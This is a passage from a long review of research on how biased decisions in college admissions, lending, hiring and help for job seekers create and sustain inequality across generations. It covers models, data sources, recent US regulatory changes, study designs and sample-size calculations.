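In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model a college with a fixed number of places and two groups that start out identical. Each person is either a high type, with good prospects, or a low type. The college admits high types first. If it can't take everyone of a given type, it accepts the same share of that type from each group. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that fills every place, always puts high types first and treats the groups equally.

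In the first version of the model, called equal advantage, nobody benefits from belonging to a particular group. In the main example, 90% of admitted students become or remain high types. Rejected high types have a 40% chance of staying high types, and rejected low types stay low. Each child starts with the parent's final type. If the college has places for 30% of the population, both groups end up with an average of 27% high types, even if their shares started far apart.

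This convergence can be slow. The model's equations imply that, near the steady state, about 86% of a gap survives each generation (p + k = 0.86), so halving it takes nearly five generations, or about 140 years. Inequality lasts longer when college is more effective, because students from the leading group rarely fail to become high types. If 99% of students became high types, halving the gap would take 48 generations.

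Luck also keeps creating new gaps between groups. With places for 10% of the population and only ten people in each group, one group can sometimes have nearly all the high types. Good and bad luck average out in large populations, so the effect matters more for promotions in a small firm, or a fellowship with few winners, than for university admissions as a whole.

The second version adds an "affinity advantage". Rejected members of whichever group has more high types get a small extra chance of becoming or remaining high types, perhaps because they know more people who can help them find work. The table shows the long-run result when there are places for 30% of the population and, for simplicity, rejected high types have no other chance of keeping their status.

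| Extra chance for the leading group | High types in the leading group | High types in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| 1 percentage point | 30% | 25% |
| 3 points | 35% | 20% |
| 10 points | 52% | 7% |
| 15 points | 60% | 0% |

Chance decides which group takes the lead, and the advantage then makes the lead permanent. When places are scarce, a much smaller advantage is enough to shut the other group out completely. It takes an extra chance of 40 percentage points if the college has places for 40% of the population, but only 2.5 points if it has places for 10%.

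The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the leading group gets the full advantage even if it leads by one person. If the extra chance instead grew with the size of the lead, by less than about 0.2 points for each point of lead, the same equations would bring small gaps back to zero. Networks probably help a group more as it becomes more successful, so small leads may be less dangerous than the model implies.

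Pokharel and colleagues also ran a more detailed simulation in which ability varied continuously and each group had 500 people. When the leading group's rejected members got an average boost of 6% of the initial standard deviation in ability, that group took about 60% of places. The simulation covered 500 generations, or roughly 15,000 years, so it shows the long-run outcome but provides little evidence about the next century.

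### When equal admission rates produce equal qualifications

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, ask whether demographic parity in admissions eventually makes the groups equally qualified. In their model, the institution can tell exactly who is qualified and has no fixed number of places. Its decisions change how many people in each group are qualified in the next round.

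Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. The institution can achieve parity by admitting 30% of each group, which means turning away half of A's qualified applicants, or by admitting 60% of each, which means accepting 43% of B's unqualified applicants. It chooses the option with the smaller loss, as employers did under the hiring quotas.

Turning away qualified people in A makes the groups equal in the long run if people who are already qualified are at least as likely to be qualified next time as those who aren't. But both groups may end up with fewer qualified people. Accepting unqualified people in B doesn't always make the groups equal, but when it does, the final share of qualified people is at least as high as it would have been without parity. Mouzannar and colleagues suggest that this could explain both sides of the debate over "mismatch", the claim that affirmative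 action harms students by admitting them to colleges they aren't ready for.

Parity can also leave group B permanently behind when the groups would have become equal without it. This may happen if admission without the right preparation makes people less likely to become qualified.

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) describe cases in lending where changing the cutoff for everyone either preserves the gap between two groups or hurts the better-off group without helping the other. In such cases, reducing the penalty for late payments may work better. The equivalent for colleges would be to make life easier for people without a degree, so that less depends on who gets a place.

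Some gaps do close quickly. Mouzannar and colleagues note that 13% of American men and 8% of women aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree in 1967, compared with 32% and 33% in 2015. A 1972 law against sex discrimination in education probably helped. But parents' wealth can carry gaps between races or classes into the next generation, which it doesn't do for the gap between men and women because they grow up in the same families.

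### How much children inherit

The models of family status and wealth assume that families who get ahead tend to stay there. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2019) measured this with census and tax data in *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*. They ranked parents and children by income from 0 to 100. Children whose parents ranked 10 points higher ranked about 3.5 points higher themselves, on average. The parents of Black children ranked 33 on average, compared with 58 for the parents of white children. If mobility were the same for both races, that 25-point gap would shrink to 9 points in one generation and 3 in two.

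Mobility differs greatly by race. According to The Nation's *What the Big New Study About Race and Mobility Doesn’t Tell Us*, 41% of white children from the richest fifth of families stay in the top fifth as adults, but only 18% of Black children do. If parents' income made no difference, the figure would be 20%. Black men who grew up in families at the 75th income percentile end up 12 percentiles lower than white men from equally rich families.

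In the recurrence, the gap eventually settles at around 18 points if about 35% of it carries over and something adds 12 new points in each generation. Two-thirds of the gap is then new each time. This is only a rough estimate, because the 12 points apply to men from one income level. The data also don't show how much of the new gap comes from biased decisions rather than other causes, such as the neighbourhoods where children grow up.

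This is a problem for the simplest version of Heidari and Kleinberg's model, in which a family that moves up never falls back. If a Black graduate's children are likely to lose much of her gain, her success adds less to the next generation than the planner expects. But that loss also makes a temporary preference unlikely to close the gap. Heidari and Kleinberg leave to future work a version in which mobility differs by race.

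These models also keep the rates of success and inheritance fixed forever, although some of the real rates changed noticeably within 14 years. Leading on Opportunity (2024), a group that works on economic mobility, quotes a follow-up study comparing Americans born in 1978 and 1992. The prospects of children from low-income Black families improved sharply in the Southeast and the industrial Midwest, but remained worse than those of low-income white children in almost every county.

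### The racial wealth gap since 1860

Wealth gaps close much more slowly than one might expect from these income figures. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that white Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans in 1860, when most Black Americans were enslaved. The ratio fell to 10 by 1920 and 7 by the 1950s, but seventy years later it was still 6.

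The researchers then calculated what would have happened if both groups had saved the same share of their income and earned the same capital gains since the end of slavery. White Americans would still have three times as much wealth per person today, mainly because the groups' starting wealth was so unequal. Acharya and colleagues' model leaves out this lasting effect of starting wealth. It resets a group's wealth in every generation according to college admissions, so in the model a university that admitted students on talent alone could end the gap in about thirty years.

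The wealth gap has widened again since the 1980s. One reason, according to Derenoncourt and colleagues, is that Black households hold almost two-thirds of their wealth in homes and only a small part in stocks, while stock prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950.

Derenoncourt and colleagues can broadly reproduce the whole pattern, including the gap that stops closing, using only starting wealth, income growth, savings and capital gains. A gap might also stop closing because a group is caught below a tipping point, but their model doesn't need one. The two explanations imply different effects for a large one-off transfer, such as reparations for slavery. If there is a tipping point, a big enough payment could close the gap permanently. In their model, a payment narrows the gap immediately, but the effect fades unless savings and capital gains also become more equal.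 The historical data fit their model well, although the United States has never made a transfer large enough to test the alternative.

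## Data and study designs that could measure effects over decades

Two explanations of the racial wealth gap fit the same 160 years of history, and most of the other gaps also have more than one possible cause. To find out how a biased decision affects inequality over decades, researchers would have to observe four things about the same people:

- the score and the decision, which show whether the rule added bias (b)
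- how refused applicants would have done if accepted, which shows which refusals were wrong
- later income, which shows what the decision cost and how fast the loss fades (p)
- the next decision, which shows whether the loss made another refusal likelier (k)

The South African loan experiment came close, but it followed people for only two years and recorded whether they had a credit score, not whether the next lender accepted them.

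### Who holds the data

| Source | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Linked credit, tax and census records | Credit scores, missed payments, incomes, parents | Lenders' decisions |
| Mortgage disclosures | Applications, refusals, applicants' race and income | Names, so nobody can follow an applicant |
| Employer-employee records | Employers and wages over a career | Applicants whom employers rejected |
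| Court files | Charges, bail decisions, convictions, later arrests | Earnings |
| Platform data | Who saw which advertisement | Later jobs and wages |

Linking these sources would fill many of the gaps, as Bakker and colleagues did for credit scores and family background. However, credit files show an application only as an inquiry, so researchers have to guess that an applicant was refused when no new account appears. Adding lenders' application records would probably be the most useful next step. None of these sources shows how refused applicants would have done if they had been approved, so study design matters as much as data.

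Recent changes in US law will make some of the data scarcer. In 2010 Congress required lenders to report applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities, partly to help enforce fair-lending laws. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates US lenders, issued a rule to implement the requirement in 2023 but repeatedly postponed it. In May 2026 it narrowed the rule and moved the compliance date to 1 January 2028, according to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*.

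The CFPB's new rule on small business lending data covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 small business loans a year (previously 100) and only businesses with revenue of up to $1 million (previously $5 million). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that lenders will no longer have to give their reasons for refusals or the prices of their loans. Without the reasons, it is harder to tell whether a refusal was based on a credit score or something else. The CFPB says it intends to expand the data over time. But according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the congressional watchdog, the CFPB also accepts that the change may leave less data for enforcing fair-lending laws, and it counts lower "reputational risks" from public analysis as a benefit to lenders.

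Mortgage disclosures are older and cover more of their market, although the CFPB exempts lenders with $59 million or less in assets from collecting the data in 2026.

A separate rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the main US law against credit discrimination, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders will probably have less reason to run disparate-impact tests, whose results researchers would want to see. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to disadvantaged groups and could have shown whether temporary support has lasting effects.

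### Four ways to make a fair comparison

Researchers can compare applicants just above and just below a loan cutoff for decades at little cost, if the lender keeps its scores and someone links them to tax records. The comparison fails if loan officers can move favoured applicants above the cutoff. If most people just below the cutoff get a loan elsewhere within three years, a later difference in income shows the effect of a delay, not of permanent exclusion. A study of how a refusal affects the next loan decision also has to include people who never applied again, since the refusal may have discouraged them.

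The bail studies used the random assignment of judges to compare defendants who got strict judges with those who got lenient ones. A single algorithm doesn't have strict and lenient versions, so to use this design, a company would have to randomly assign applicants to two versions of its software. Because the assignment was random, researchers could still validly compare the two groups thirty years later.

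If regions adopt an algorithm at different times, known as **staggered adoption**, researchers can compare early adopters with regions that haven't adopted it yet. This can capture effects on a whole market, such as when one applicant loses a job and another gains it. But the comparison group disappears once every region has adopted the algorithm, and using early adopters in its place can hide the effect completely. Suppose an algorithm widens the income gap by 1 point a year, and region A adopts it in 2010 and region B in 2015. Between 2015 and 2020 the gap grows by 5 points in both regions, so comparing them would suggest that adoption in B had no effect.

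**Randomly approving applicants near the cutoff** gives the clearest evidence, because it also shows how some applicants the lender would normally refuse turn out. Randomly refusing people who qualify under the lender's own rule is hard to justify. Random approval is easier to defend but can still hurt those who default. The lender could promise to cancel their debts, but then the experiment would measure the effect of a much safer loan than the real one. In bail, random release could also harm people who never agreed to take part.

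Randomising loan decisions is easiest to defend for applicants the lender is unsure about, which leaves out those far below the approval cutoff. A lender also could not ethically keep refusing the same people for twenty years. An experiment can randomise one decision and follow its effects for decades, but extending the result to a lifetime of biased decisions would require a model.

### How many people a study needs

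The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose bias denies 5% of a group something worth 2% of earnings. The group's average earnings then fall by only 0.1%. The number of people a study needs in each arm (those with the bias and those without) is

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 in log earnings, which vary a lot between people.

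| Comparison | Difference in earnings | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 0.1% | 10 million |
| Marginal people only | 2% | 25,000 |
| Marginal people, if half of the random assignments are ignored | 1% | 100,000 |
| Marginal people after 10 years, if the effect fades by 10% a year | 0.7% | 210,000 |
| Marginal people after 20 years, if the effect fades by 10% a year | 0.2% | 1.7 million |

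Even 10 million people per arm might not be enough for the first comparison, because if the arms are different regions, ordinary differences in wage growth could easily exceed 0.1%. Comparing marginal people is far more practical, and researchers can then multiply the result by the share of the group that the bias affects. Adjusting for past earnings would also help, halving every number in the last column if past earnings explain half of the variation.

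Feedback may be easier to detect than lost income. If lenders normally accept about half of applicants, a study needs about 10,000 people per arm to detect a 2-point fall in the chance of acceptance on their next application. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about k within a few years, long before they could measure the effect on lifetime earnings.

### A forecast for Swiss jobseekers

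All of these designs need a system that is already making decisions. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, show how an agency could estimate a system's effects before it deploys one. They ask how an algorithm that allocates help to unemployed people would change the gender gap in long-term unemployment (at least 12 months without work).

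Their data come from about 100,000 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. After restricting the sample to German-speaking cantons and making other exclusions, they had 64,296 people and used half of them for the simulation. Caseworkers had decided who got one of six kinds of programme, such as a computer course, and who got none. To forecast the rate of long-term unemployment among women, the method multiplies three numbers for each type of woman and each programme, then adds up the results:

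**share of women of that type × chance that the new rule gives them that programme × their rate of long-term unemployment in that programme**

Suppose half of women are at low risk, with a rate of 30% without training and 25% with it. The other half are at high risk, with rates of 60% and 45%. If half of all women get training at random, the overall rate is 40%. If all the training places go to the high-risk half instead, it falls to 37.5%. Repeating the calculation for men gives the new gender gap.

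The old data supply the first and third numbers, and the proposed policy supplies the second. This works only under five assumptions:

- The outcome on record for each person is the one that her programme produced.
- The data include everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the person's chance of finding work.
- The new rule gives no type of person a programme that such people never had before.
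- Each programme works as well as it did before.
- The new rule doesn't change who becomes unemployed or what their records look like.

The second assumption is more plausible here than in most studies, because the data include the caseworkers' assessments of their clients. Vocational and computer courses each seemed to cut long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points. Job search programmes, which were much more common, seemed to raise it by about 3 points.

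Zezulka and Genin then simulated several policies. The table shows a Belgian-style policy that helps the people at highest risk first and gives each person the most effective programme that still has room.

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary risk score | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Risk score adjusted for equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
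| Ordinary score, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Adjusted score, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The fairness rule left women worse off than the ordinary score did. Women were at higher risk than men, but the rule brought their scores closer to men's, so fewer women got places on the effective courses. Demographic parity also led to larger gaps than the ordinary score did. Whether lowering a group's scores helps or harms it depends on what a high score leads to. With loans and bail, a high risk score leads to refusal, so lowering a group's scores would help its members get accepted.

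The Austrian plan, which puts people with middling prospects first, produced the same overall rate of long-term unemployment as the Belgian policy (38.6%) and a slightly larger gap (3.4 points). The simulation does not support the argument by the plan's supporters that helping those with the worst prospects is inefficient. Matching people to the right programme affected the overall rate more than the order in which they were helped. Compared with assigning programmes at random, matching cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points, or 3.7 points with five times as many places.

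These forecasts are more precise than the evidence justifies, because they don't allow for errors in the estimated effect of each programme on each person. The difference of 0.2 points between the Belgian and Austrian gaps could easily be noise. The results with five times as many places are the most doubtful. If many more people take computer courses and compete for the same jobs, some will get work only at the expense of others, and the courses will become less effective.

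For long-term inequality, the last of the five assumptions matters most because it rules out feedback. Zezulka and Genin admit that it is strictly false, since some people who find work will lose it again and return with different records. They hope the effect is small, which may be reasonable over a year or two but is less so over thirty years, when many people will have returned several times. Their data cover only 36 months, which is too short to estimate how one round of help changes the next. They recommend that agencies assign some places at random so that researchers can check such forecasts later.

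### A simulation with many rounds

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) simulates many rounds, but with invented people. Each person has two skills, and one of two groups has less of the second skill on average. Employers see both skills, while the employment service sees only the first. The service uses the records of earlier jobseekers to predict who will struggle to find work, then gives people training that raises both skills.

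When the service's model also used group membership, the skill gap among jobseekers shrank under every policy but never closed. When the model ignored group membership, the gap hardly changed in most cases. But using group membership also meant that 10% to 20% of the people the model labelled as having poor prospects had good ones, and got the label only because of their group. That share was about twice as high when employers were biased. The choice of whom to help mattered less, though the gap shrank least when the service helped only people with good prospects.

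A study that looks only at current jobseekers, borrowers or defendants could mistake people leaving the pool for progress. In one result with biased employers and a model that ignored group membership, helping only people with good prospects narrowed the gap between groups. The gap narrowed because the more skilled members of the advantaged group found jobs and left the pool, which lowered the average skill of those who stayed.

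In this simulation, people who find a job never return to the pool of jobseekers, and new jobseekers always arrive with the original skill gap. The simulation therefore shows where the pool settles, not how help affects a career or the next generation. It also assumes there are enough jobs for everyone with the right skills.

### Counting bias from earlier decisions

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that testing a hiring system with the same résumé under two names doesn't always work well, because many algorithms don't use race or gender as inputs. The software may treat identical résumés the same even though earlier discrimination has made real applicants' résumés different.

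Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to count both. Researchers first choose a starting point, such as the moment people look for their first job. Total discrimination is the difference in how decision-makers later treat people from two groups who were equally qualified at that point. It has two parts:

**total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination**

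Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people with the same file, while systemic discrimination is a difference that arises because earlier discrimination changed people's files. In the recurrence, direct discrimination is part of b. Systemic discrimination belongs to k because today's decision responds to a gap that earlier decisions made.

Bohren and colleagues measured both parts by sending invented applications to car companies. Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with typically white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with typically Black names. Among applicants with experience, the rates were 31% and 27%. Hiring managers said they offered a job to 55% of the inexperienced applicants they called back and 71% of the experienced ones. A typical area had eight openings.

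A rough calculation from these averages shows how the bias accumulates. Suppose everyone applies for eight first jobs, and then for a second job, with or without experience from a first.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Black applicants with white applicants' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a first job | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| Chance of an offer from one later application | 19.7% | 12.7% | 15.6% |

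About 4.0 points of the 7.0-point gap are direct discrimination. The other 3.0 are systemic and result from fewer Black applicants having had a first job. Bohren and colleagues estimate that the systemic part is about half of the total, so an audit of the second job alone would miss about half of the discrimination.

The gap between the groups' chances of getting a first job depends on the number of openings. With one opening, the gap is 7 percentage points, and with eight it is 25. With fifty it is only 2, because nearly everyone eventually finds a job. Reducing bias in first jobs should therefore do the most good where openings are neither very scarce nor plentiful.

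In their second experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for identical résumés with male or female names, and 296 hiring managers rated the candidates. Men with letters written for men got wage offers 21% higher than women with letters written for women. When the letters differed only in names and pronouns, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The experiment can't show how much letters by human referees contribute to the gender pay gap, but it shows that a difference in wording can carry bias from one decision to the next.

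The estimate depends on the starting point. If researchers start at the second job application, they miss bias in first jobs. If they start at birth and assume that everyone is equal then, they count the whole gap as discrimination, whatever caused it. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the same idea to annual earnings and estimates direct discrimination against Black workers at $2,230 and total discrimination at $3,740. Those figures come from statistical adjustments, not an experiment, so they could include the effects of other differences between workers.

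### What would count against each loop

A study that finds no feedback is informative only if it is precise. With a b of 2% and a p of 0.6, the gap settles at 5% if k is zero and at 20% if k is 0.3. A study whose 95% interval for k includes both values cannot reliably tell these outcomes apart. The table lists findings that, if precise enough, would count against each kind of loop.

| What the loop works through | Finding that would count against it |
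|---|---|
| Who applies | Refused people keep applying as often as similar people who were luckier |
| The person's job or finances | Randomly approved and refused applicants soon have the same incomes |
| The person's record | Erasing an old mark doesn't change the next decision |
| Recorded outcomes | Sending extra patrols to random places doesn't raise recorded crime there |
| The model's training data | Adding randomly accepted applicants to the data doesn't change whom the model selects |
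| Investment in skills | People don't train more after employers relax their standards and the change becomes widely known |
| Parents and children | Children of people just above a cutoff earn no more than children of people just below it |

The US bankruptcy study already comes close to the third finding for jobs, though not for credit.

Loops with a tipping point are harder to rule out, because their models predict that the effect of a small push will fade. A trial of the $10,000 bonus in the earlier hiring example would have looked like evidence against the loop, although a bonus just over twice as large closed the gap for good. To test for a tipping point, researchers would need to compare pushes of several sizes, including at least one large enough to pass the supposed threshold, and track the gap after each one ended. If the gap reopened even after the largest push, a tipping point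 within that range would be unlikely.
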